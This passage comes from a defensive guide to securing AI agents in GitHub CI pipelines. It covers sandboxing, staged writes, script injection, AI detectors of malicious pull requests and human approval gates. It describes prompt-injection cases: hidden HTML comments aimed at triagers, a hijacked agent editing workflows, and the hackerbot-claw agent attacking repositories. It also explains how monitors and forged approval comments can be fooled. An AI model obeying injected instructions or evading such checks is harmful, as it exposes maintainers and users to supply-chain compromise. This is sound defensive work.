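      --volume "$PWD/CLAUDE.md:/work/CLAUDE.md:ro" \
      --volume "$RUNNER_TEMP/task.md:/task.md:ro" \
      --volume "$RUNNER_TEMP/model.sock:/run/model.sock" \
      ghcr.io/example-library/agent:1.0 /task.md
```

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--network none` | Blocks all connections and name lookups from the container |
| `--read-only`, `--tmpfs /tmp` | Makes the system read-only, with temporary files in memory |
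| `--user`, `--cap-drop ALL`, `no-new-privileges` | Withholds administrator powers |
| `--memory`, `--pids-limit` | Stops a runaway program from exhausting the runner |
| `/work` | Gives the agent one writable copy of the library |
| Volumes ending in `:ro` | Protect Git's configuration, the workflow files, the instruction file and the task |
| `model.sock` | Connects the harness to the model proxy |

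The model proxy runs outside the container and forwards only the type of request the harness needs. It should also discard any key the agent supplies. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could use an attacker's key to send the library's data to the attacker's account with the same vendor, which is an allowed destination.

Docker copies the runner's environment variables into the container only if the command specifies them, so the maintainers don't need to filter them. They should never mount Docker's control socket.

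These settings rule out some useful work. The agent can't add a package that the workflow hasn't installed, and tests that need the internet will fail. If a task needs a new package, the agent can name it in its answer and a maintainer can decide whether to add it. The agent also can't improve the library's workflows or its instruction file, which is a reasonable restriction for a tool that reads issues written by strangers.

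The container protects the runner only while the agent's code stays inside it. If a later step in the same job ran the tests directly on the runner, the agent's new code would run outside the sandbox, on the machine where the proxy keeps the model key. The job should therefore save the edited files without running them and leave everything else to a separate job.

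## Separating proposed changes from applied changes

The library's code-writing agent finishes its run with edited files but no way to publish them. Opening a pull request with those files requires a token that can write to the repository. A staged write keeps that token away from the agent. The agent records its proposed change as a request, and a separate job, which runs no model, checks the request against fixed rules and applies it only if it passes.

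The Hacker News (2026) reports that RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found a flaw in Claude Code Action that let an attacker take over a vulnerable public repository by opening one issue. The workflow did not separate proposed changes from applied ones, and it had read and write access by default. Anthropic's own repository for the action used the same workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that download it. Anthropic fixed the core flaw within four days of RyotaK's report in January and added further protection in the spring. If the agent's job had only had a read-only token, a hijacked agent could have done little more to the repository than submit requests.

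This limit doesn't depend on the model's judgment. If the write job accepts only one label from a list of four, an attacker who controls every word the model produces can only choose one of those labels or none. A job that accepts free-text comments lets the attacker do much more, and a job that accepts code lets them do the most. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) acknowledges that an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. In GitLost, for example, the agent leaked a private file through a comment it had permission to post.

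### GitHub Agentic Workflows, from compilation to application

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became generally available on October 28, 2026, builds staged writes into every stage of a run. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the product's designers assumed the agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't, and would misuse its permitted channels.

Maintainers write each automation as a Markdown file, with settings at the top and instructions in plain English below. A compiler turns this into an ordinary workflow file whose name ends in `.lock.yml`, so an organization's existing runner groups and policies still apply to it (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler rejects invalid settings and any expression that isn't on an approved list. In strict mode, the default, it also rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the list of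 permitted domains. Maintainers can also have it run three outside security scanners.

The compiler also replaces each action's version label with the identifier of one exact commit. The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026) describes the attack this guards against. Attackers moved every existing label of an action called `actions-cool/issues-helper` to a malicious commit, so any workflow that referenced the action by label rather than by a known-good commit would fetch the malicious code on its next run.

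When an event starts the compiled workflow, the first jobs check the role of the person who triggered the event and clean the text that the agent will read. The cleaning disables mentions of other users, converts HTML tags, strips control characters, replaces links to unapproved domains with the word "redacted", and cuts off anything beyond half a megabyte or 65,000 lines. It does not remove hostile requests written in ordinary English.

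The agent then runs in its own container with a read-only workflow token. Three trusted containers control what it can reach:

| Container | What it does | What it keeps from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Sends web traffic through a proxy that permits only listed domains | Direct network access |
| API proxy | Forwards requests to the model | The model's key |
| MCP gateway | Starts each MCP server in a container of its own | The credentials for those servers |

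A hijacked agent and any program it starts can still use the model, because the API proxy doesn't identify which program in the agent's container is calling it. The default spending cap, $10 per run according to Rojas, limits the cost. The containers share the runner's kernel, and GitHub warns that its other guarantees may not hold if that layer fails. Since the general release, maintainers have been able to run the agent in a very small virtual machine instead.

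GitHub's descriptions of the agent's file access don't quite match. The agent needs the compilers on the runner, so GitHub lets it see the runner's files, mostly read-only. In GitHub's architecture document, the runner's home and temporary directories are writable. GitHub's engineers write that empty layers cover selected paths, but they don't list those paths. Teams with self-hosted runners should make sure the home directory contains no credentials.

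To request a write, the agent calls a tool that checks the request's structure and appends it to a file. This tool runs in the same environment as the agent, so its check mainly helps the agent correct accidental errors. When the agent finishes, GitHub saves the file as an artifact, and later jobs download it. One of these jobs, which the agent can't reach, runs the check that security depends on.

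A detection job then examines the requests. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent, prompted to look for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code. The job receives the workflow's prompt, the requested writes and the proposed edits, but not the live repository. GitHub lets maintainers choose a different engine, add conventional scanners, use scanners alone or turn detection off. Using a different engine is probably worth the effort, because text that misled the agent may also mislead a second copy of the same model.

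The write jobs run last. They allow only the types of change that the maintainers listed, limit the number of each and clean the text again. Each job should have only the permissions its task needs, so a job that adds comments can't change code. Changes to other repositories need explicit permission.

| Stage | What determines the result |
|---|---|
| Compilation | Fixed rules |
| Role check and input cleaning | Fixed rules |
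| The agent's run | A model, within limits that the containers and the token enforce |
| Recording requests | A model chooses the content; fixed rules check the structure |
| Threat detection | A model by default; scanners if the maintainers add them |
| Limits on type and number, output cleaning | Fixed rules |
| Applying the change | Fixed code, after a human reviewer if the maintainers require one |

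The fixed limits still apply if the detector misses an attack. But if the maintainers set those limits too loosely, only the detector and any human reviewer can stop an attack. Numerical limits are also easy to misjudge because they apply to each run. With a maximum of three pull requests per run, a hijacked agent that runs once for each of the library's 100 weekly issues could open 300 pull requests a week.

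GitHub's specification also addresses the kind of shared storage that left Cline exposed. It separates the memory an agent keeps between runs by trust level, so a less trusted run can't write to memory that a more trusted run uses. Another feature lets maintainers preview an agent's writes without applying them, which is a sensible way to start. GitHub calls this "staged mode", although real writes are staged too. The specification is a working draft, and GitHub doesn't yet provide tests to check whether an implementation conforms to it.

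InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reported that, at the general release, the protections didn't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. An agent whose own job has a writable token can skip the staging, though maintainers would presumably have to leave strict mode to give it one. Custom jobs, which maintainers add to the workflow themselves, can do whatever their permissions allow, including acting on the model's answer without checking it. Anyone reviewing such a workflow should read the compiled `.lock.yml` file, which shows every job's permissions, and ask why each job with write access needs it.

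### Treating the agent's answer as untrusted data

Maintainers can build staged writes without GitHub's system, as long as the write job treats the model's answer as untrusted input. The job should reject any answer that doesn't fit a fixed schema, and where possible, each field should accept only values from a list. The job must also never insert the answer into the text of a script.

The library's triager can meet all of these conditions in a few lines. Its first job asks the model for a label, and this job applies it:

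```yaml
  label:                        # no AI in this job
    needs: triage
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
    steps:
      - name: Apply one permitted label
        env:
          ANSWER: ${{ needs.triage.outputs.label }}  # the model's answer
          ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}    # from GitHub's record
          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
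          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
        run: |
          case "$ANSWER" in
            bug|documentation|feature|question)
              gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$ANSWER" ;;
            *)
              echo "Not a permitted label"; exit 1 ;;
          esac
```

The position of the `${{ }}` expressions matters most. GitHub replaces each expression with its value before the shell reads the script. If an expression in the `run` section inserted the model's answer, the answer would become part of the script. In the `env` section, the answer becomes an environment variable, which the shell reads as data while the script runs. The quotation marks around `"$ANSWER"` keep the shell from splitting the value into several arguments.

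The same mistake is possible in other languages. *GitHub Stories* describes a workflow that inserted log text into a JavaScript program and could have executed part of that text as code. The fix was again to pass the text through an environment variable.

A comment or summary can't come from a list of allowed values, but the write job can still limit its length, remove links and mentions, and pass it to the next program as a file.

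### Script injection without an AI tool

Programmers call this fault script injection, and it was common before pipelines used AI. GitHub (2023) was already advising maintainers on how to limit the damage.

On September 1, 2026, an attacker tested the weakness on a large scale. The security company Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, all posted within 45 minutes. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarizes Radware's findings from a report in The Register. Each post hid a shell command in an HTML comment, which is invisible on the web page but included in the text a workflow receives. The command could run only where a workflow inserted that text directly into shell code.

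Radware's researchers found the campaign while studying prompt injection, but these commands targeted the shell, so a model's resistance to hostile instructions was irrelevant. Screening by reputation would also have helped little, because the posts came from 74 accounts, many with a legitimate history. The researchers take that history as a sign that the attacker had stolen the accounts.

Logs from real runs contained evidence that the command had executed in two of the 61 repositories. Radware can't say whether the attacker gained write access or changed any code. The attack took 45 minutes, so even a low success rate could make it worthwhile. Datadog Security Labs' *case for github actions security* cites a finding that an AI-powered attacker called hackerbot-claw executed code in more than half of the repositories it targeted.

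These faults spread when people copy workflows. UT Austin's *A free GitHub account was all it took* describes Cordyceps, a misconfiguration that researchers found in thousands of repositories. It attributes the problem to developers who copy templates without fully understanding them, and to AI assistants that reproduce the same insecure patterns. An AI assistant asked to write a validation job could therefore introduce the fault that the job is supposed to prevent. The library's maintainers should scan all of their workflows, including those without AI, with a tool such as zizmor, which looks for this kind of mistake.

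### A staged pull request for the example library

Suppose a stranger opens issue 212, which reports that the library misreads dates in leap years, and a maintainer assigns it to the code-writing agent. The agent runs in the container described earlier, with one more writable folder for its results. The harness saves the edits there as `change.patch` and an explanation as `summary.txt`. After the container stops, the agent's job confirms that both are ordinary files, because a link could make the upload step read some other file on the runner. It then uploads them as an artifact called `proposal`, and this job takes over:

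```yaml
  propose:                      # no AI and no model key in this job
    needs: agent
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: write           # push a branch
      pull-requests: write      # open the pull request
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7      # a clean copy of the default branch
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@v4
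        with:
          name: proposal
          path: ${{ runner.temp }}/proposal
      - name: Record the edits without writing them to disk
        run: git apply --cached "$RUNNER_TEMP/proposal/change.patch"
      - name: Check the edits and clean the summary
        run: python3 tools/check_proposal.py "$RUNNER_TEMP/proposal"
      - name: Open a draft pull request
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
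          ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
          BRANCH: agent/run-${{ github.run_id }}
        run: |
          git config user.name "library-agent"
          git config user.email "agent@example.com"
          git commit --message "Proposed change for issue $ISSUE"
          gh auth setup-git
          git push origin "HEAD:refs/heads/$BRANCH"
          gh pr create --draft --head "$BRANCH" \
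            --title "Proposed change for issue $ISSUE" \
            --body-file "$RUNNER_TEMP/proposal/clean-summary.md"
```

The `--cached` option adds the edits to Git's index, the record of what the next commit will contain, without changing the files on disk. Even if the agent has tried to replace `tools/check_proposal.py`, the job still runs the default branch's version, so no code that the agent wrote can run with access to the writable token.

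The check is a small program invented for this example. It asks Git which files the commit would change, so it judges exactly what Git is about to record. It applies these rules:

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Changes only in `src/`, `test/` and `docs/` | Edits to workflows, instruction files, dependencies or the check itself |
| No links, binary files or new executable files | Content that a reviewer can't read |
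| No deleted test files | An agent making a failing test pass by removing it |
| At most 20 files and 1,000 changed lines | A change too large for anyone to review carefully |
| A summary of at most 5,000 characters, without links or mentions | Harmful links and unwanted notifications |

Suppose that issue 212 also contains hidden text that persuades the agent to add a package and rewrite the release workflow. The container's read-only folders block the workflow edit on the disk, but a hijacked agent can still put any change into the patch. The check finds `package.json` and a workflow file in the commit and stops the job before any branch exists. It rejects the whole proposal, including the permitted changes, because they came from the same misled agent.

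A more careful attacker might ask only for a subtle fault in `src/dates.js`. That change passes every rule, and the job opens a draft pull request. This proposal can't affect the library's users until somebody merges it. The tests will execute the new code before the merge, so they must run without secrets. A maintainer may have to start the tests by hand, since GitHub restricts workflows triggered by a workflow token.

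### From merge to release

The `contents: write` permission covers the default branch as well as new ones. Without further rules, the job could push straight to the code that the library publishes every week. The maintainers therefore protect the default branch so that changes can reach it only through a pull request that has passed the required checks and been approved. They allow no exemptions, even for administrators or apps. A project that publishes whenever somebody adds a version tag should restrict tags too, because the same permission covers them.

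Requiring a pull request also hinders attackers with stolen accounts. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* reports that in the November campaign Help Net Security covered, the attackers pushed a malicious script directly to default branches, ran it through GitHub Actions and quickly reverted the change. A protected branch would have blocked that push unless the stolen account could bypass the rules.

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but it only checks which account opened the request. The agent's pull requests are opened by a bot account, so the maintainer who assigned issue 212 could also be the only person to approve the result. The library can avoid this by asking a different maintainer to approve, or by requiring two approvals. A less obvious problem is that the `propose` job needs a repository setting that lets workflows both create and approve pull requests. The maintainers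 should therefore also require approval from a code owner, a person listed as responsible for the files in question, which a workflow's approval can't replace.

Giving each automation its own identity also helps. GitLab (2026) released scheduled automations in beta in November. Each runs under a separate service account with limited permissions, so the audit records distinguish an agent's changes from a person's. The author name in a commit doesn't reliably identify who made a change, because Git accepts any name. TechRadar's *GitHub hit with another major attack* reports that an attacker posing as an automated "build-bot" infected more than 5,500 repositories in the Megalodon campaign.

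Workflow files need the strictest rules because anyone who can change them can change the other controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* describes how two accounts pushed a credential-stealing workflow named `security-audit.yml` to hundreds of repositories on October 8, 2026, using routine-looking commit messages. The library's maintainers make themselves code owners of `.github/`, the instruction file, `package.json` and `tools/`. But branch protection covers only the branches it names, so the registry credential still has to stay in its restricted environment.

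The weekly release starts from a clean copy of the default branch and builds the package again. It uses no cache and no files from earlier test runs, because those runs executed the agent's code before anyone had reviewed it. The build runs in a job without credentials, because the library's dependencies can execute code there too. A second job, which can publish to the registry, uploads the finished package without running it.

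Rebuilding ensures that the package comes from the merged code, but that code may itself be malicious. A maintainer of Tiledesk, one of the projects that Megalodon infected, unknowingly published versions 2.18.6 to 2.18.12 of the project's npm package with a backdoor. The malicious code was already in the repository, and the attacker never accessed the npm account.

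## Using AI reviewers and scanners to find malicious changes

Tiledesk's maintainer had permission to publish the package, so tighter permissions would not have kept the backdoor out. Someone had to recognize the malicious code before the release. Many projects now use AI reviewers and scanners for this, but these tools look for different things, and one that is good at finding one kind of problem may be little help in finding another.

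| What the tool looks for | Example | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental vulnerabilities | A token comparison that leaks information through its timing | A known kind of programming mistake |
| Deliberate malice | A test that sends credentials to a stranger's server | The purpose of the change |
| Instructions aimed at an AI tool | A hidden note telling the triager to pass an issue | Who wrote the text, and whose tool will read it |

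Malicious code often contains no programming errors. The credential-stealing test works as its author intended, so a scanner that looks for such errors may report nothing. A prompt-injection filter would also pass the test, because it isn't addressed to an AI tool. An issue written to hijack the triager, however, may contain no code.

Maintainers also have to respond differently to malicious changes than to mistakes. They can ask a contributor to fix a mistake, but if they find malicious code, they need to know whether it has already run. Closing an issue that contains injected instructions isn't enough, because an agent can still read the text.

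### What static rules and models can see

A static scanner reads code without running it and compares it with fixed rules. It takes little compute, produces the same results for the same code, and isn't swayed by persuasive comments in the code. It works best on faults with a recognizable form, such as outside text inserted into a shell command.

Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues at Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, point out in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that a legitimate change to a permissions system can look just like an abusive one. A language model can assess whether the code fits the stated purpose of the change, or whether an unknown author has a plausible reason to edit the release process. In a test, Datadog's detector flagged the commit behind the 2025 attack on tj-actions, a widely used workflow component, partly because of its misleading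 commit message. However, Datadog appears to have run the test after the attack was public, so the model's training data may have included information about it.

Fixed wording rules are poor at detecting prompt injections. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched a month of GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed text from repository owners and AI review tools, 116 of the 123 remaining matches were false positives. Many were ordinary English, and others came from programmers discussing or testing prompt injection, which is a common topic on GitHub.

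The two researchers, from the security company Radware and the Technion in Israel, had more success with a rule that looked for text GitHub doesn't display, mostly in HTML comments. This works whatever the attacker's wording or language. But 3.4% of the items they scanned contained hidden text, nearly all of it harmless, so they still needed models and a manual review to sort it.

### Datadog's two-stage detector

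Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week across its internal and public repositories, more than its security staff could read closely. Its detector, BewAIre, began as a single model that judged each change. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, describe a later version with two models, which works roughly like this:

1. The system collects a change and adds context, such as the author and the type of repository.
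2. It splits a very large change into chunks, between files where possible. One malicious chunk makes the whole change malicious.
3. An inexpensive model, the filter, labels the change suspicious or benign. Benign changes go no further.
4. A stronger model, the investigator, examines each suspicious change. It can read other files, list earlier commits, check the author's history and look up dependencies.
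5. If the investigator confirms the suspicion, Datadog's security staff receive an alert with a written explanation and decide what to do.

The investigator is affordable because it examines few changes. Datadog now scans software packages as well, and Doutre and colleagues estimate that scanning one of median size costs 2.5 cents, assuming the filter clears 95% of packages.

If the filter clears an attack, the investigator can't correct the mistake, so Datadog tuned the filter to be more suspicious. The filter had also accepted web addresses that imitated Datadog's own. To catch these, Datadog added a simple rule-based program that compares the addresses in a change with a list of likely imitations before the model reads the change.

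Doutre and colleagues tested the system on 690 diffs, which are records of the lines a change adds and removes. Adding the investigator raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false positives from 17 to 0. These accuracy figures imply 18 errors without the investigator and one with it, so the system missed one attack in both cases. The article doesn't give the number of malicious diffs, so readers can't calculate the detection rate from this test.

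Lamb and colleagues had earlier reported a false positive rate of 0.03% for the single-model version, down from over 10% in the first prototypes. They also reported a balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign changes that the tool clears, so the detection rate would have to be at least 87% even if the tool cleared every benign change.

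The 0.03% false alarm rate is hard to reconcile with the later test, where 17 false alarms among at most 689 benign diffs give a rate of about 2.5%, roughly 80 times higher. The later filter may flag changes more readily, or Datadog may have filled the test with benign changes that look dangerous. The lower figure probably comes from live use, since a single false alarm in a test of a few hundred changes would exceed it. A rate measured on one collection of changes may not apply to another.

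Datadog ran all of these tests on its own tool, which it also offers to customers. Its staff assembled the test data and used past false alarms to improve both the data and the model's instructions, so the tool may do better on these examples than on unfamiliar ones. Datadog's penetration testers tried to fool the detector, but tests by an independent team would provide stronger evidence.

The package scanner detected 95.5% of the confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's collection. In May 2026 it flagged a malicious update to the npm package node-ipc within five minutes, and Datadog told its customers less than 50 minutes after the update appeared. Detection this fast makes it worthwhile to wait a few days before adopting a new version.

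### The hackerbot-claw attacks

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public repositories. Its owner presented it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven targets and reports that the attacker ran code in at least four of them. One belonged to Datadog. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, give a timeline for February 27:

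| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:26:25 | The attacker opens a pull request |
| 5:26:42 | The attacker's command runs in the pipeline and fails |
| 5:26:58 | Datadog's detector raises an alert |
| 5:44:30 | The attacker opens another pull request |
| 5:44:45 | The new command runs |
| 5:46:45 | The attacker pushes a harmless commit to a new branch |
| 16:28 | Datadog merges a fix |

The detector needed only 33 seconds, but the attacker's command had run 16 seconds before the alert. The workflow contained the script injection fault described earlier, this time through the names of changed files, and its token could write to the repository. Several other controls kept the damage small:

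| Possible harm | What averted it |
|---|---|
| Changes to the default branch | A rule that requires a pull request |
| New or altered version tags | A rule that restricts who can write tags |
| A workflow that approves its own pull request | An organization-wide setting |
| Theft of important secrets | The workflow had none |
| More attacks through the same fault | The fix, which followed the alert |

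Permissions therefore prevented the immediate harm, and detection helped Datadog close the hole the same day. According to Sharma, the fixes limited who could start the workflow, passed the file names as data and reduced the token permissions in eight workflow files. The alert came over 17 minutes before the attacker's next pull request, so if it had automatically paused that repository's workflows, it would have stopped the command that succeeded.

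About two hours later, the attacker opened two issues in another Datadog repository, with instructions aimed at its AI triager. Claude recognized and refused both. Hamsen and colleagues add that a hijacked triager couldn't have reached sensitive secrets, opened a pull request or changed any code. They don't rely on the refusal, citing Anthropic's estimate that an attacker who makes 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 has a 21.7% chance of success.

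Claude also refused the attacker's instructions at the ambient-code project, where the attacker had replaced the instruction file that an AI reviewer loaded. Datadog's branch and tag rules worked too, and the ambient-code harness let the reviewer do little more than read and comment. Sharma therefore overstates when calling Claude's refusal the only defense that worked in the whole campaign.

The attacker also made six attempts in 18 hours against awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go programming language. The first four failed, the last two ran, and the final one stole a token with write access to the repository. The maintainers could have prevented the theft by pausing the workflow after any of the failures.

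The worst outcome was at Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner. Sharma reports that the attacker stole a personal access token through a `pull_request_target` workflow that ran a fork's code, and used it 19 minutes later to push directly to the repository. The token also made it possible to take the repository private and delete years of releases. According to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later*, at least 33 workflows across the organization used that token.

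Aqua Security disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but later found that it had missed some. On March 19, an attacker used the remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious code, and to publish a malicious version of Trivy itself. BoostSecurity believes Aqua probably never replaced the stolen token. Aqua had already known about the break-in for more than two weeks, so a better detector in its pipeline would not have solved the problem.

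Static rules could have helped before the attack began. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, lists the weaknesses that the attacker looked for, including privileged triggers, code from forks, unchecked text in shell scripts and missing checks on who can start a workflow. A scanner can find all of these in a workflow file before an attacker does.

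### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Let *p* be the share of changes that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose that one of Datadog's 10,000 weekly pull requests is malicious and that the detector catches 90% of attacks. At the 0.03% false positive rate that Lamb and colleagues reported, the other 9,999 pull requests produce about three false alarms a week. The detector also raises an average of 0.9 real alarms, so 0.9 out of 3.9, or about 23%, are real. The result depends heavily on the false positive rate:

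| False positive rate | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.03% | 3 | 23% |
| 0.003% | 0.3 | 75% |

A security team can easily investigate four alarms a week, so a detector that is wrong about three times in four can still be very useful. With 1,000 false alarms a week, the staff would soon stop reading them. An alarm shouldn't lead automatically to a permanent ban, because the same table shows that even at 0.03%, most of the people banned would be innocent.

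Datadog's later test produced no false positives, but it was too small to show that the detector avoids this problem. At most 689 of the 690 diffs were benign, and a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.43% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 689 benign diffs. At 10,000 pull requests a week, that rate would produce 43 false alarms, and only 2% of alarms would be real. If only half of the test diffs were benign, the test couldn't rule out twice as many false alarms.

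The test gives good evidence that the investigator clears most of the filter's false alarms. If it cleared only 84% of them, it would have had about a 5% chance of clearing all 17. To show with similar confidence that the overall false-alarm rate is below 0.03%, Datadog would need about 10,000 benign changes without a false alarm, roughly a week of its normal traffic. The detection rate is much harder to measure in live use, because staff investigate the alarms but nobody rereads the thousands of changes the detector cleared.

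Independent research suggests that a 90% detection rate is optimistic for carefully prepared attacks. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) found that AI reviewers detected 50–60% of malicious changes in one review setting and 16–22% in another. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) found that misleading pull request descriptions could get known vulnerabilities past AI reviewers, and that removing the descriptions restored detection in the affected cases.

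Neither result measures Datadog's detector, but if its detection rate fell to 20% in the example above, only about 6% of its alarms would be real. Maintainers can defend against misleading descriptions by giving the detector only the edits. However, it then can't detect when a change does something other than what its author claims, so running it both with and without the description may be worth the extra cost.

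### How common hidden instructions are

Nakibly and Babo provide the best available estimate of how often people hide instructions to AI tools on GitHub. They scanned about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026, and confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text addressed to AI tools. Only 43 of these were malicious:

| Purpose of the hidden text | Cases | Share |
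|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own AI tools | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an AI tool writes, such as its language or tone | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting or exposing other people's AI tools | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking other people's AI tools | 43 | 2% |

That is one attack in about 3.3 million items. At that rate, the hypothetical library would receive about one every 450 years, so the earlier assumption that one in a thousand of its issues and pull requests is hostile looks pessimistic. However, the study leaves out malicious code and instructions in plain view, including the kind of ordinary request that worked in GitLost. Attackers also choose their targets. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to six large technology companies, and nine named the target agent's tools or output fields, which suggests the attackers had read the workflow first.

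The study also contains a real example of the base-rate problem. Of the items the researchers later reviewed by hand, their second AI model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 of those were. It had put the other 11 attacks in the wrong category. Many false alarms are hard to avoid because the same words can be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote them. For example, a comment telling the project's own triager to skip a check is ordinary configuration if a maintainer wrote it, but an attack if a stranger did.

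To test whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five current models with simulated tools. Four models followed none of the attacks' instructions. OpenAI's small, fast gpt-5.6-luna followed the instructions in eight attacks (19%), seven of which targeted issue triagers. Maintainers often choose small models for triage because the tool runs on every new issue, so this result matters more than the average across all five models suggests. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the test provides little evidence about longer runs or repeated attempts.

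Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, which stops the attack but leaves the issue without a label. Removing the HTML comments before the model read the text stopped every attack, but it would also break projects that use hidden comments to run their own tools. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing only the comments that outsiders wrote. The library doesn't use hidden comments in this way, so its maintainers can remove them all.

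### Acting on a verdict

An AI detector's verdict should be able to add restrictions but never remove them. If a clean verdict could release a secret or replace a required review, an attacker would only have to fool the detector. Nakibly and Babo likewise advise against letting a model's verdict open a security gate alone. The library's maintainers adopt these rules:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
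| A fixed rule finds something the library never accepts, such as an agent's edit to a workflow file | Block the change |
| The AI detector finds a change suspicious | Hold it until a maintainer has looked |
| The detector crashes or runs out of time | Hold it until a new run succeeds or a maintainer has looked |
| Suspicious code has already run, or the same account tries again | Escalate to whoever handles security incidents |
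| The detector finds nothing | Continue with the usual checks and reviews |

Holding a pull request suits an uncertain verdict because a maintainer can lift the hold. If the alarm is false, an honest contributor loses some time but keeps their account and pull request. The hold should block the merge, stop workflows from running the change, and keep the library's other AI tools from reading it. This is possible only if the workflows wait for the verdict before running. In Datadog's case, a wait of about half a minute would have been enough.

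Responders should start an escalation by establishing, as in Datadog's procedure, which secrets the workflow could reach, what its token could do, and whether the attacker could have changed code or published files. They should pause the affected workflow while they find out. If a credential may have leaked, they should replace it and then test that the old one no longer works, a step that might have prevented a second incident at both Cline and Aqua Security.

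The detector reads hostile text, so an attacker can try to hijack it like any other AI tool. An investigator such as Datadog's is more exposed than a simple filter because it has tools. The library's maintainers therefore give the investigator a read-only token, load its instructions from the default branch and never let it run the code it examines. It returns either "suspicious" or "clear", and a separate job without AI passes the check only if the answer is "clear". The written explanation goes privately to the maintainers so that an attacker can't use it to improve the next attempt, and they treat it as untrusted text.

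The maintainers also have to prevent outsiders from forging the verdict. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden comments recording that a change was approved, was ready to merge or had bypassed a check. Anyone who can comment on an issue can type the same text, and a script that doesn't verify the author would accept it. The library's workflows therefore ignore verdicts in comments and use only the result of the check, which outsiders can't set.

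## Placing human approval where it can stop an action

The library's maintainers now hold a suspicious change until one of them has looked at it. This is an approval gate, a point where the pipeline waits for a named person or group to permit the next step. Like a blocking check, a gate can protect only the steps that come after it.

### Four places for a gate

| Gate | Execution points that come after it | What the approver needs to see | Number of decisions |
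|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI tool runs on outside work | All of them, if builds and tests wait too | The raw text, including hidden comments, and any edits to workflows, instruction files or dependencies | One for each outside issue or pull request |
| Before a single command | That command | What will execute, which files it can change and where it can connect | Many for each task |
| Before merge | The merge, the release and installation by users | Every changed line in the final version | One for each pull request, and another if the change is altered |
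| Before release or deployment | The release job and installation by users | Everything that differs from the last release, including dependencies and the finished package | One for each release |

Only the first gate comes before a model reads hostile text. Examples are GitHub's approval step for first-time contributors and a rule that a maintainer must label or assign an issue before an agent starts on it. The approver has little evidence at this stage, because nobody has tested or reviewed the work. She can notice that a pull request rewrites an instruction file, but she would probably approve a plausible request like the one in GitLost. Her approval therefore shouldn't release any secrets to the job.

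Prompts that ask for approval of each command suit a developer who is present while the agent works. In an unattended pipeline, no one can answer them, so the harness has to apply a fixed rule or pass the decision to another model. Each prompt also covers only one step of the work, and several commands that look harmless can together cause harm.

Approvers have the most information at the merge gate, where they can read the whole change, the test results and the AI reviewer's comments. But five of the eight execution points have already passed by then, so relying on this gate is safe only if the earlier jobs ran without valuable credentials.

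A release gate requires the fewest approval decisions and can catch changes that never went through review. If Tiledesk's maintainer had compared the new package with the previous one and looked for the pull request behind each difference, he might have found the backdoor.

### How platforms enforce a gate

On GitHub, maintainers can build a release gate with an environment. They name up to six people or teams as required reviewers, and any job that uses the environment can't run or receive its secrets until one of them approves. One approval is enough, so each extra reviewer adds an account that an attacker could steal and use to approve the job. Maintainers can also prevent the person who started a run from approving it. Administrators can bypass the gate unless maintainers disable this. GitHub has limited required reviewers in private repositories to its Enterprise plan, so teams on cheaper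 plans may lack this option.

The library already requires a pull request and an approval to merge into its default branch. Two more settings deal with later changes to a pull request. One cancels existing approvals when new commits arrive. Without it, an attacker could get a harmless change approved and then add harmful code. The other requires approval from someone other than the person who made the latest push. This is useful with a code-writing agent, because a maintainer who adds a correction to the agent's branch could otherwise approve her own code.

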